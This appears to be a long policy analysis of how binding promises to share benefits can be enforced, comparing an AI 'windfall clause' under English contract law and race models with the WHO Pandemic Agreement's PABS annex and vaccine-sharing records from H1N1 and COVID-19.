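As an invented example, suppose deploying costs $1 trillion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each side $20 trillion. If the follower gets nothing, both sides are ready to deploy once the system is worth $1.25 trillion. The leader expects a profit only above $6.25 trillion, counting its own expected loss from a catastrophe. Between those two values it deploys at an expected loss, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". Deployment is worthwhile only above $11.25 trillion when both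 sides' losses are counted.

Giving the follower a share of the prize raises the prize value at which the sides rush. A 10% share, again roughly what the illustrative brackets would take at 2% of GWP, raises it only from $1.25 trillion to $1.56 trillion. A 44% share raises it to $11.25 trillion, and at 50% neither side has any reason to go first.

Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to share the prize like this, but in the model the shared money goes to the rival, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would pay it to a public fund. If 44% went to a fund that the rival did not care about, the same equations would put the threshold at only $2.25 trillion. Sharing the prize ends the rush because the loser gets something, so a clause meant to slow a race would have to pay the losers or fund things they value.

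Both models assume that the winner pays. Tan proposes collateral for a different promise. Developers would put money in escrow before deployment and lose it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, but nothing similar secures the follower's share.

### What a court could do about a breach

English law is a useful test because companies from many countries choose it for their international contracts and Google DeepMind is an English company. The predictions below are based on ordinary contract cases, and a court could rule differently.

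Recipients are in their strongest position after a windfall, because the firm has published its profits, the formula gives the amount owed, and a judge does not need to rely on a forecast. A firm that wanted to escape paying would therefore do better to break the contract earlier, while the windfall was still only possible.

At that point the recipients have to prove what they lost. English damages aim to put them where they would have been if the firm had kept its promise, but cover only losses that both parties could have expected as a likely enough result of a breach. When a loss depends on later events, the judge estimates the chances and disregards any that are no more than "remote speculation". The recipients would have to persuade the judge that the firm was on course to earn more than 1% of everything the world produces, probably using evidence that only the firm had. The firm's lawyers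 could quote its own directors, who agreed to the clause because a windfall was so unlikely.

The recipients could instead ask for *specific performance*, an order to carry out the contract. Judges grant it at their discretion, usually when money would not be an adequate remedy. Since the clause is a promise of money, a judge might well decide that damages were adequate. The recipients also cannot get an order if they gave nothing in return for the promise, so the distributor should at least make a small payment or provide some service.

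Weak remedies make it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it, which lawyers and economists call *efficient breach*. Suppose a firm expects to owe $251 billion next year. If it breaks the contract now, the recipients have a 30% chance of winning $50 billion from a cautious judge, so expected damages are $15 billion. With no bond to forfeit, the firm keeps its promise only if the damage to its reputation would cost it at least $236 billion.

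A firm could also try to avoid the clause by selling the valuable part of its business to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. If the business were worth $3 trillion, for example, the clause might take $2 trillion and leave shareholders $1 trillion. If the firm sold it for less than $3 trillion, the clause would take its share of the proceeds, and shareholders would get less than the $1 trillion they would have had by keeping it.

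That works if the buyer pays the firm. But the buyer could instead give its own shares directly to the firm's shareholders, who would then gain from any deal worth more than $1 trillion unless a court undid it. To get an order against the buyer, the recipients would need to show what the business was worth on the day of the sale and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. English courts will look through a sham company that the seller set up for the purpose, but they protect an honest buyer. A clause requiring advance notice of any sale would help, because the recipients could then ask for an injunction before the sale went through. A general duty of good faith, which American contract law implies, would help less under English law because English courts tend to read such duties narrowly.

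The parties could try to settle damages in advance, by naming a large sum or by agreeing in writing that a windfall is not remote speculation, but the rule against penalties limits this. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a contract may not punish a breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party. A judge who thinks a windfall is fantasy may find a clause worth billions disproportionate and refuse to enforce it. The rule could also affect bonds. A $5 billion deposit securing $10 billion of promised services looks proportionate, but a similar deposit securing a share of a windfall that might never arrive would be harder to defend.

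A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could value the lost payments, and English courts rarely overturn such a panel's decisions. But the firm would nominate experts who doubted that AI would produce such large profits, and it would know more about its own prospects than anyone on the panel.

The firm's home state could tax the windfall before the clause pays out, and a private contract cannot prevent that. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause should give way to a well-designed global tax, though not to a poorly designed national one. They find that distinction too hard to write into a contract, so they suggest letting an independent body decide. A government could also defeat the clause through competition law, though this is less likely. If British authorities decided that developers had adopted the clause together in a way that restricted competition, the contracts would be void.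 A developer might then prefer to pay its fine and keep the rest of the windfall.

### A million to one

Even a perfect remedy is of little use to recipients who cannot afford to pursue it. Cullen (2022), in *Jan Leike*, published a critique along these lines that Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, had written in 2020. (Cullen is Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report.)

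Leike imagines a signatory that earns $11 trillion in a year and finds it rational to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to find a loophole in the clause. The people drafting the clause today might have $10 million at best, a millionth of that amount.

Under the illustrative brackets, a firm with profits of $11 trillion would owe just under $2 trillion if gross world product were $120 trillion, so it would be irrational for the firm to spend more than that to escape one year's payment. This lowers the ratio from a million to one to about 200,000 to one, which is still not reassuring.

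Leike looked for precedents for a million-to-one ratio in legal spending and found nothing close. When tobacco companies had to pay American states $206 billion over 25 years, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000 for the ratio to reach a million. In the British "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who had about £30,000 and lost. That ratio was less than a thousand to one.

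These cases compare what two sides spent on the same dispute, while Leike's ratio compares drafters working now with lawyers working decades later. The recipients can hire lawyers later too, and Leike credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the point that they would also have a reason to spend trillions, if they could raise the money. Commenters under Cullen's post added that extra spending on lawyers must eventually stop helping, and that rich states might pay to defend the clause. Paolo Bova, of the race model, who made the second suggestion, doubted that states already doing well out of AI would.

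The critique still holds on timing, because recipients most need money for lawyers before they have received any. O'Keefe and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2020, since a firm that owes a windfall payment would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Among other things, they suggested that the distributor should get access to any AI system that would give the firm an advantage in court.

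### From a promise to a security

Cullen O'Keefe was "not very sold" on the critique, and replied with four ways to strengthen the clause. Their effects differ.

The simplest remedy is to have one recipient, or very few. If millions of people each held a small claim, none of them would find it worth suing, but a single distributor holding the whole claim would. *Fee-shifting*, which makes the firm pay the legal costs of those trying to enforce the clause, helps recipients who lack the money to sue. Both measures raise the recipients' chance of winning, but neither sets any money aside. In the earlier example, doubling that chance from 30% to 60% raises expected damages from $15 billion to $30 billion, compared with a payment of $251 billion.

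The next suggestion is to borrow covenants from loan contracts, such as rules about the firm's accounts, indemnifying the recipient and where the firm has its legal home. Lenders use these to catch trouble early. A recipient could likewise sue if the firm moved abroad or stopped publishing proper accounts, which is much easier to prove than a future windfall. Covenants also make it harder for the firm to put its assets out of reach, but the firm still holds the assets and the recipient still has to sue.

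The last option, which O'Keefe calls the "gold standard," is to turn the promised payment into a security, a financial instrument that its holder can own and sell. The 2020 report had already described one candidate, a *contingent convertible bond* that turns into shares in the firm once the firm earns windfall profits. This bond is a claim on the firm that the recipient holds from the start, not a forfeitable deposit.

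Holding the security helps the recipient in two ways. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over a unique kind of share than to pay a disputed sum, so the judge might not need to guess what the windfall would have been worth. The recipient could also sell the security to investors with enough money and motive to fight the firm in court, which partly answers Leike's objection. The tobacco settlement is a rough precedent, since some states created financial derivatives on the payments they were due.

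A security of this kind is closer to collateral than a bare promise is, but it is still a claim on the firm. If the firm goes bankrupt or its best business moves to another company, the holder may end up with shares worth little or nothing. Shares handed over on signing would be safer, since the firm could not withhold them later. But they would be an early part of the benefit rather than collateral, because the recipient keeps them whether or not the firm meets its obligations. To make them collateral, the firm would have to place them with a neutral holder who would release them to the recipient only after a default.

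The security's sale price would also show how investors valued the promise. In the 2060 example, the claim to $488 billion a year was worth between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion in 2019, before any discount for the risk that the firm would avoid paying. Poorer countries could spend the proceeds at once, but they would have given up their share of the windfall.

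## The WHO Pandemic Agreement: contracts with manufacturers alongside duties on states

The Pandemic Agreement also relies on contracts with companies, but manufacturers would hand over products instead of part of their profits. WHO's member states adopted it in May 2025, with the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in mind. Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system in outline. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share its genetic sequence and samples, and in return they would get vaccines, treatments, tests and other benefits.

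These countries have the same problem as the poorer countries in the AI example, because they have to do their part first. A country cannot take back a virus sample once foreign laboratories have it, and any vaccine will arrive months later. The member states agreed that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits should be "on an equal footing", but left most of the details to an annex that they are still negotiating.

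### What Article 12.6 requires of manufacturers

Article 12.6 of the WHO agreement applies only in a *pandemic emergency*, the highest level of alarm in the international rules on outbreaks. The disease must be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society or trade, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require a coordinated international response. Each "participating manufacturer" must then give WHO rapid access to some of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes against that pathogen, under a legally binding contract with WHO.

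The contract must give WHO access "targeting 20%" of the manufacturer's real-time production. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the targeted share for WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility based on the nature and capacity" of each company.

Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses of a vaccine a month. It must give WHO at least 10 million of them for free and should aim to reserve another 10 million for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Only the first 10% is a minimum, and the 20% total is a target, so the manufacturer could reserve 4 million doses instead and argue that it had no more to spare. WHO would also have to agree the price with the manufacturer and find the money.

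The "real time" requirement matters as much as the percentages. A manufacturer that owed WHO 120 million doses by the end of the year could serve its paying customers first and deliver everything in December. If it owes a share of its output as it produces it, WHO gets doses in the first month too, which makes it harder to put off delivery. But the arrangement is still a set-aside, and the manufacturer posts no deposit that it could lose by failing to deliver.

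Summaries of the clause can make it sound broader than it is. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, describes manufacturers donating at least 10% and reserving a further 10% "at cost", both in pandemics and in public health emergencies of international concern, a wider category that has included outbreaks of Ebola and mpox. For these emergencies, Article 12.7 provides only for "options regarding access", with no percentage. The price in Article 12.6 is "affordable", which could be above or below cost.

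### No manufacturer owes anything yet

Contrary to a common claim, the agreement does not yet oblige drug makers to give up a tenth of their pandemic products, and several things would have to happen before it did.

1. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopts the annex. Until then, no country can sign the agreement.
2. Sixty countries or regional organisations ratify the agreement, which brings it into force.
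3. A manufacturer signs a contract with WHO.
4. WHO determines that there is a pandemic emergency.

A manufacturer that skipped the third step would owe nothing under Article 12.6, even if it had completed all the others. The agreement does not define "participating manufacturer" and, in a footnote, leaves the definition to the annex. In January 2026, the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* still listed manufacturers' obligations as unsettled.

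A European Union draft, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines a participating manufacturer as one that has "willingly entered into" a contract with WHO, so participation is entirely up to the company. The Third World Network objects to a gap in a different draft, from the officials chairing the negotiations. Its definition leaves out companies that develop a product and pay others to make it, although WHO's 2011 influenza framework counts developers as manufacturers. An AI agreement could have the same gap if the duty to share computing capacity fell on whoever runs the data centres, because a developer that rented all its computers might owe nothing.

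### Softer duties for states

A manufacturer that signs a contract takes on a firmer duty to share products than any the agreement places on states. The table compares that duty with the main provisions on states.

| Subject | Article | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's output | 12.6 | Each participating manufacturer "shall make available" a share, with at least 10% donated |
| A state's own purchases | 14.3 | In a pandemic, each state "shall consider setting aside" a portion for countries in difficulty |
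| Trade restrictions | 14.4 | States "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary |
| National stockpiles | 14.6 | Each state "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its expected needs |
| Compliance by states | 19.6 | A "non-punitive" mechanism makes non-binding recommendations |
| Disputes between states | 23 | Diplomacy, with arbitration only if the states agree to it in writing |
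| Leaving the agreement | 30 | A state can give notice after two years and is out one year later |

A state would comply with Article 14.3 if it considered setting aside some of its vaccines and then decided to keep them all. The wording on trade matters most for the manufacturers' contracts, because states do not promise not to ban exports, or to exempt doses that a company owes to WHO. Under Article 22.2, WHO's secretariat cannot order a state to change its laws or policies.

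Suppose a manufacturer signs a contract with WHO, and its home state bans vaccine exports during a pandemic. The state can say that its ban is targeted and temporary. Article 23 covers only disputes between parties to the agreement, and WHO is not a party, so it cannot use that article to take the state to arbitration. WHO could bring a claim against the manufacturer, which would blame the ban. Whether the ban excuses the manufacturer would depend on the contract, and nobody has agreed on its terms.

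The negotiators could still use the annex to close this gap. Article 12.5 requires the annex to provide for implementation that will "facilitate the manufacture and export" of the products, so they could add a duty on every state to let doses due to WHO under a signed contract leave its territory. That would be a much more useful promise from a home state than a general recognition that trade restrictions should be proportionate.

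Contracts have one advantage over the treaty when a state changes its mind. A state can leave the agreement as little as three years after joining, well before a promise like the one in the AI example would fall due. Its departure would not by itself cancel a manufacturer's contract with WHO, because the state is not a party to it. The company would remain bound for the agreed term, though its home state could still block the exports.

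Developing countries also worry that their own duty will be the strictest. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while letting the users of those pathogens choose whether to opt in. That combination would bind the poorer countries before anyone owed them anything. The annex could avoid this by starting the duty to share only once a minimum number of manufacturers had signed. Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme uses the same principle, since a country risks its money only once all the others have paid.

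### Standard contracts now or minimum terms for later

Negotiators disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only binding minimum requirements, which WHO would later use to negotiate individual agreements with manufacturers. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing in the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Geneva Telegram* series, reports that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Most belonged to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, a coalition of developing countries. The EU and other industrialised countries resisted, arguing that rules covering everyone from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to get their pathogens elsewhere.

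A promise to share vaccines, like the Windfall Clause, costs a company less if it signs early. Suppose a manufacturer can make a billion doses of a pandemic vaccine for $5 each and sell them all for $20 each, a profit of $15 billion. (These numbers are invented.) Donating 100 million doses and selling another 100 million to WHO for $8 each would reduce that profit by $3.2 billion. But if the manufacturer signs years earlier, when it has only a 5% chance of being the company with the successful vaccine, the expected cost is $160 million.

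Developing countries have also made the timing argument. When the eighth round of talks opened in September 2026, Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, asked for benefits that would not depend on "ad hoc negotiations" in the middle of a pandemic (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to.

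The objection about small companies is reasonable, but it mostly concerns what the contracts contain. A university laboratory studying a virus could sign a short contract with no duty to donate vaccines, while a company selling them would sign the full one. Leaving the laboratory out entirely could let companies avoid the contracts too. *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex*, which criticizes the draft prepared by the officials chairing the talks, objects that only commercial users would have to sign contracts, while researchers would face "terms and conditions" that it considers unenforceable. The Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine began in a university laboratory. If a company licensed a similar vaccine from researchers who had received the virus sample under lighter terms, it might never need to ask WHO for the sample itself.

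In May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the negotiations by a year and expressly made developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO" part of the negotiators' task. Buder thinks this leaves less room for voluntary commitments. The Assembly's decision does not settle who writes the terms or when. According to the Third World Network, the negotiators discussed standard contracts prepared by WHO's secretariat in July but did not agree on them.

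### The federated and hybrid models

At the same meeting, two groups presented rival designs for the whole system. In both, WHO would coordinate a network of laboratories, recognise databases that met common standards, and attach a lasting identifier to each sample so that others could trace its use. Manufacturers would also sign binding contracts. The designs differ mainly over whether a manufacturer could get a pathogen before signing.

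Under the Africa Group's *federated model*, countries would keep their samples and data. Each user would register once with a central catalogue, which would pass its requests to the country or regional centre holding the data (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). The user would run its analysis there and take away only the results. Before any of this, a manufacturer would have to accept the centre's data agreement and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. In response to criticism that this would be slow, the Africa Group cites a similar European genomic network that covers 22 countries and responds to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

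The federated model reduces the need to trust manufacturers, because they get nothing until they have signed. But a manufacturer would learn what it needed from the data in the first weeks and owe the vaccines months later, so the countries would still depend on a court, the company's reputation or its need for future data to ensure delivery.

The EU's *hybrid model* assumes that countries will keep sharing pathogens in many ways, as they do now. *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), the slides that set it out, gives the country providing a sample a choice of three access conditions, labelled green, orange and red. Under green, a user gets the sample under a shipping agreement that has no benefit-sharing conditions. Under orange, the user must also commit to signing a benefit-sharing contract. Under red, the user must sign that contract before getting the sample. Genetic sequences would go into databases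 that could be open to all or require registration. Countries could also share pathogens outside the system, on whatever terms they could negotiate.

Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that the hybrid model allows access without any benefit-sharing conditions and, for sequences, anonymous access. She argues that this breaks Article 12's requirement of equal footing. Supporters of the model reply that no country has to share openly, and that critics should compare it with "today's fragmented reality" rather than with an ideal system, which might not attract the companies that generate the benefits. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention also prefers a hybrid, because scientists already use a mix of open and restricted databases, but she wants enforceable benefit-sharing obligations added.

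A country gains less than it seems from being free to set its own conditions. Suppose an outbreak reaches five countries, and four insist on a contract while the fifth shares samples without one. A manufacturer needs only one good sample, so it goes to the fifth country, and the other four lose their bargaining power. Each country may also face pressure to waive the contract, either from a donor or because it wants a vaccine quickly.

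The orange light also depends on whether the annex will include a standard contract, which is unsettled. If the annex contained a complete contract, a manufacturer that committed to sign it would be committing to known terms that a court could enforce. Without one, the manufacturer would be promising to agree on terms later. English courts, for example, generally refuse to enforce an agreement to agree, so a manufacturer could take the sample, negotiate for a year and still owe nothing.

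Member states had not agreed on either model by the end of 2026. In September a delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries refused access contracts and early benefits. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller epidemics, but would promise products in return only for a full pandemic.

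The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a target of May 2027, when the World Health Assembly next meets. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the November talks made progress on sharing benefits within a legally binding system, with three more sessions to follow in January, February and March. The Assembly had already missed its first deadline, in May 2026. Even if it adopts the annex in 2027, the sixty ratifications will take longer.

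### What would make a manufacturer sign

Both models use access to pathogens as the main inducement for manufacturers to sign. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a nonprofit that works on access to medicines, thinks this inducement is weak. It argues that the virus that causes COVID-19 spread so quickly that researchers could easily find samples, and that many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the PABS system (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). A company that can get a virus elsewhere has little reason to commit a fifth of its production in exchange for access.

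Tracing who used a pathogen is also becoming harder. Love argues that if a drug company trained an AI model on millions of viral sequences and used it to design a vaccine, nobody could prove which sequence the design came from, so a duty that depends on having used a particular country's data would be nearly impossible to enforce. Love also objects that such a duty could slow the response to outbreaks, because scientists work faster when they can combine data freely.

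KEI would instead have governments use their control over access to their markets. Its draft annex would require each party to ensure that any manufacturer seeking to register or sell pandemic products in its territory has a contract with WHO that meets Article 12.6. The duty would apply whether or not the manufacturer had used PABS samples or data. Love argues that a company can get a virus from another source but cannot replace a large national market.

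That is usually a stronger lever, but it may be weakest in a pandemic. The manufacturer in the example makes $15 billion without a WHO contract and $11.8 billion with one. If it does not sign, it can still earn $11.8 billion by selling about 790 million of its one billion doses in countries that do not require a contract, so it signs only if those countries would buy fewer than that. When vaccines are scarce, they may well buy all one billion.

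The threat is also difficult to carry out. A health minister would have to refuse an effective vaccine during a pandemic because its maker had not signed a contract that mainly benefits other countries. The minister would gain nothing by doing so, and the manufacturer would know it. KEI's draft limits the sanction to products for the pathogen concerned, so governments could not withhold approval of the company's other medicines. Extending the sanction to those medicines would put more pressure on the company but also harm more patients.

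Governments could make the demand earlier, while companies still want something from them. Many vaccines depend on public money for research or on advance orders. A government could make a WHO contract a condition of the grant or the order, and Love suggests that donors do something similar when they buy products. Under Article 14.2, states are already asked to consider equitable-access provisions in their publicly funded purchase agreements. If the annex required these provisions, states would have to act before the pandemic, when companies would have more to lose by refusing.

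Love concedes that manufacturers or governments could ignore any of these obligations, and that some governments invoked something like national security during COVID-19. KEI argues only that its approach gives WHO more leverage if enough countries take part. That condition may explain why governments have been slow to adopt the approach. Love attributes the opposition to countries that do not want to enforce the allocations and countries that doubt others would.

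Developing countries have a further reason for caution, because they control access to pathogens in their territory, while the markets that manufacturers most want are usually in richer countries. If they gave up access contracts and relied on market approval instead, their benefits would depend on the EU and others being willing to refuse to approve products. In September Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected replacing the link between access and benefits with voluntary contributions. KEI's proposal is mandatory, but it also weakens that link. Love answers that the proposal would set a minimum and that WHO could still attach further conditions to access. Developing countries could therefore ask for both the proposal and conditions on access, although each additional obligation would make the EU harder to persuade.

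The drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, objects to the obligations themselves. In July 2026, its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* warned that mandatory payments and other obligations would divert money from research on diseases that already attract too little of it, and probably reduce the number of companies taking part. IFPMA wants to preserve the set-aside in the agreement. It also argues that finance, regulation and delivery, rather than supply, have held up access in past emergencies.

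IFPMA and KEI agree that pathogen data should move freely, but IFPMA would loosen the conditions on companies, while KEI would move them to the point of sale. The industry's warning about investment deserves some weight, because the companies that would have to pay also decide whether to develop the products. But those companies have an interest in giving that warning, and supporting the set-aside commits a company to little until it signs a contract.

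### Companies in countries outside the agreement

The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026 and is not likely to join the Pandemic Agreement. A contract between WHO and one of these companies would not need American membership. Article 12.6 does not limit participating manufacturers to companies from states that have joined, and the EU's draft definition covers "any entity" that makes the products and signs. WHO could also include an arbitration clause, and American courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards against companies.

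In this respect, binding companies reaches further than binding states, but it is difficult to get an American company to sign. The US government has been arranging its own access to pathogens through bilateral health agreements with African countries, which also provide funding. Doctors Without Borders (MSF 2026) points out that these agreements require countries to share pathogens and data without concrete commitments that they will get the resulting products. If American companies can get samples this way, the PABS system has little to offer them.

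Market access would give manufacturers a better reason to sign. If the EU, Japan and Brazil all required a WHO contract before approving a pandemic vaccine, an American manufacturer would have to sign or give up those sales, whether or not its own government agreed. The same approach could reach an American AI developer that wanted customers in countries belonging to an AI agreement. But poorer countries could not do this alone, because a developer could probably do without their business. Richer members would have to bar developers that refused to sign from their own markets on the poorer countries' behalf.

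Washington could still forbid the exports, and as a non-member it would not even have promised to recognise the importance of restraint. A vaccine maker could guard against this by making some of its doses in a country that had joined the agreement, since WHO's share would come from all its factories. An AI developer could not rely on data centres abroad in the same way, because the order that Anthropic received in June 2026 covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

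## What manufacturers and governments delivered in past pandemics

The contracts planned under the Pandemic Agreement do not exist yet, but both companies and governments promised vaccines to poorer countries during the 2009 influenza pandemic and again during COVID-19. This allows a rough comparison between companies and governments.

### Donated vaccine in 2009

The committee that reviewed the pandemic response for WHO reported in 2011 that, before the 2009 pandemic, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had pledged WHO 50 million doses of vaccine against H5N1 bird flu and Sanofi Pasteur had pledged 60 million, both without a legal agreement. When a different virus, H1N1, spread around the world in spring 2009, the two companies moved their pledges to the new vaccine and raised the total to 150 million doses.

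Governments followed in September, when the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries promised to donate a tenth of their own vaccine. Marie-Paule Kieny of WHO put the total at about 50 million doses, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Six weeks later, as the legal scholar David Fidler recounts in a case study of the negotiations, the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that the country would donate nothing until all at-risk Americans had access to the vaccine, because production problems had caused shortages at home. In December she said that the United States would stand by its commitment.

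A signed agreement came months after each announcement.

| Donor | Public promise | Agreement with WHO |
|---|---|---|
| GSK | May–June 2009 | 9 November 2009 |
| Sanofi Pasteur | May–June 2009 | December 2009 |
| United States | September 2009 | 16 December 2009 |
| Australia | September 2009 | 22 December 2009 |
| France | September 2009 | 15 January 2010 |
| Switzerland | September 2009 | 16 March 2010 |
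| Italy | September 2009 | 16 April 2010 |
| United Kingdom | September 2009 | 28 May 2010 |

The companies signed before the governments did, but they had also promised first. GSK took about five months from promise to signature, the United States three and the United Kingdom eight. WHO caused part of GSK's delay because it opened negotiations only in late July and wanted to use the GSK agreement as a template for the others. Two smaller donors, CSL and MedImmune, signed on the same terms in December. Novartis declined to donate anything but agreed to help governments pass on the Novartis vaccine they had bought.

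During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, WHO planned to send 200 million vaccine doses to nearly 100 countries. Donors signed agreements to give 122.5 million, and 78 million reached 77 countries. Most of these came late. China, Hungary and Australia were vaccinating their own people by the end of September 2009, but Afghanistan received its 500,000 doses on 22 February 2010, according to WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010). Shipments to Ethiopia and Bangladesh were still arriving in July 2010, and WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August.

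Donors caused only part of the delay. A country had to sign an agreement with WHO and submit a vaccination plan before it received any vaccine, and by May 2010 only 65 of the 84 countries that had signed had finished their plans. In six cases the recipient's own regulator delayed the import. WHO's update lists deliveries by country and not by donor, so it doesn't show whether firms or governments came closer to delivering the amounts in their signed agreements.

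One promise in 2009 was kept quickly. The Swiss company Roche was storing a stockpile of its antiviral drug oseltamivir for WHO, which had intended to use it to contain an outbreak at its source. On 2 May, WHO decided to send the drugs to 71 lower-income countries and Mexico instead, and Roche agreed to change the terms. The shipments arrived between 7 and 25 May. Roche had already made and packed the drugs, so delivery did not depend on future production. WHO's review committee credited the speed to having substantial stocks ready to ship and rehearsed procedures for shipping them.

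Donating vaccine also required little sacrifice from the donors. Fidler points out that rich countries agreed to donate only after they had learned that the virus was mild and that adults needed one dose instead of two, which doubled their supply. Canada offered 5 million doses in January 2010, and KFF's *Canada To Donate 5M Doses Of H1N1 Vaccine To WHO* reports that the country still had tens of millions of unclaimed doses afterwards. These donations are weak evidence of what the same countries would do in a pandemic that was killing their own citizens.

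### Australia and CSL

The clearest case in 2009 of a government overriding its manufacturer's contract involved two rich countries. CSL, an Australian company, had agreed to sell the United States 36 million doses of vaccine for $180 million. Australia then ordered 21 million doses in May. According to Fidler, the Australian government made it clear to CSL that it had to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States.

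By August CSL had told the Americans that their vaccine would be late. Robin Robinson, the official in charge of buying the vaccine, told the Associated Press (2009) that a delay had always been possible, even though the United States had signed first. "Our laws can do the same thing," Robinson said. "We don't, but we could."

The United States cut its order to 14 million doses at the end of the year, mainly because of the delay, as CIDRAP News' *US reduces order for CSL's H1N1 vaccine* (2010) reported. At $5 a dose, CSL lost about $110 million in sales. Demand for the vaccine was already falling, so the lost doses may not have mattered much to the United States. CSL had little choice because the Australian government made it serve Australians first, and the government did not pay for the lost order.

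Canada gave its vaccine contract to a domestic manufacturer because of the risk of such bans. Poorer countries without factories could not do that.

### The influenza framework's contracts

Countries were already arguing over access to influenza vaccine before the pandemic. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share its H5N1 samples with WHO because it expected companies elsewhere to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians would not get. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and outside companies must sign a contract with WHO to get a virus from the network.

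The framework itself is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding. WHO's *SMTA 2*, the standard form, has a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a menu:

- Donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it.
- Reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices.
- Donate a set number of antiviral treatments.
- Reserve a set number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices.
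- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
- License that technology without royalties.

Vaccine makers negotiated their commitments down from the 20% of output that choosing the first two options would seem to require. Knowledge Ecology International (2023) found that their contracts generally add up to 10%, most often 8% donated and 2% reserved at affordable prices. This precedent is relevant to the Pandemic Agreement, whose 20% is also only a target.

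WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts, which have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Most of the signatories are laboratories. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 76 academic or research institutions and two large makers of diagnostics. The institutions need not offer any benefits, although 29 have volunteered some, mostly training. The vaccine supply therefore depends on a fairly small group of companies.

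If these contracts had been in place in 2009 and the companies had kept them, WHO would have had far more vaccine. Manufacturers had produced 534 million doses by 1 December, according to CIDRAP News (2010), and 11% of that is about 59 million. WHO was still negotiating most of its agreements at the time.

Under the framework, manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network also owe a combined $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. WHO has collected $350 million of the $392 million owed for 2012 to 2025, or about nine-tenths, and some of the rest may be late. No deposit secures these payments, but each one is small, and companies that make seasonal flu vaccine have a steady reason to stay on good terms with WHO because they need the network's viruses every year.

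The contracts have not yet faced the much harder test of a pandemic, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009. In a pandemic, the doses would all fall due at once, when every government wanted them. CSL, for example, explains in *Access and Health Security* that thirty governments rely on it for pandemic influenza preparedness and that it also has commitments to WHO. Its factories can fill only a limited number of vials a week. If Australia again insisted on going first, WHO's doses would have to wait, as the American order did.

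### COVAX and the Serum Institute

During COVID-19, WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up a joint purchasing scheme called COVAX. It used donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries under contracts with manufacturers, and later passed on doses that governments had donated. Its target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

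COVAX was already behind schedule by May 2021. Henrietta Fore, then head of the UN children's agency UNICEF, said that month that it was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have been delivering at least its 170 millionth. The largest reason was in India, where the Serum Institute, which made the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine under licence, was to supply 240 million of the 337 million doses COVAX had expected in the first half of the year.

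In late March 2021, as infections rose steeply at home, India put vaccine exports on hold. COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute of India by then and was expecting another 40 million that month and up to 50 million in April. Shipments to COVAX did not restart until the end of November. By April, Serum had received a legal notice from AstraZeneca over the delays, and its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said the Indian government knew about it. The notice had no effect because Serum could not ship the doses without the government's consent.

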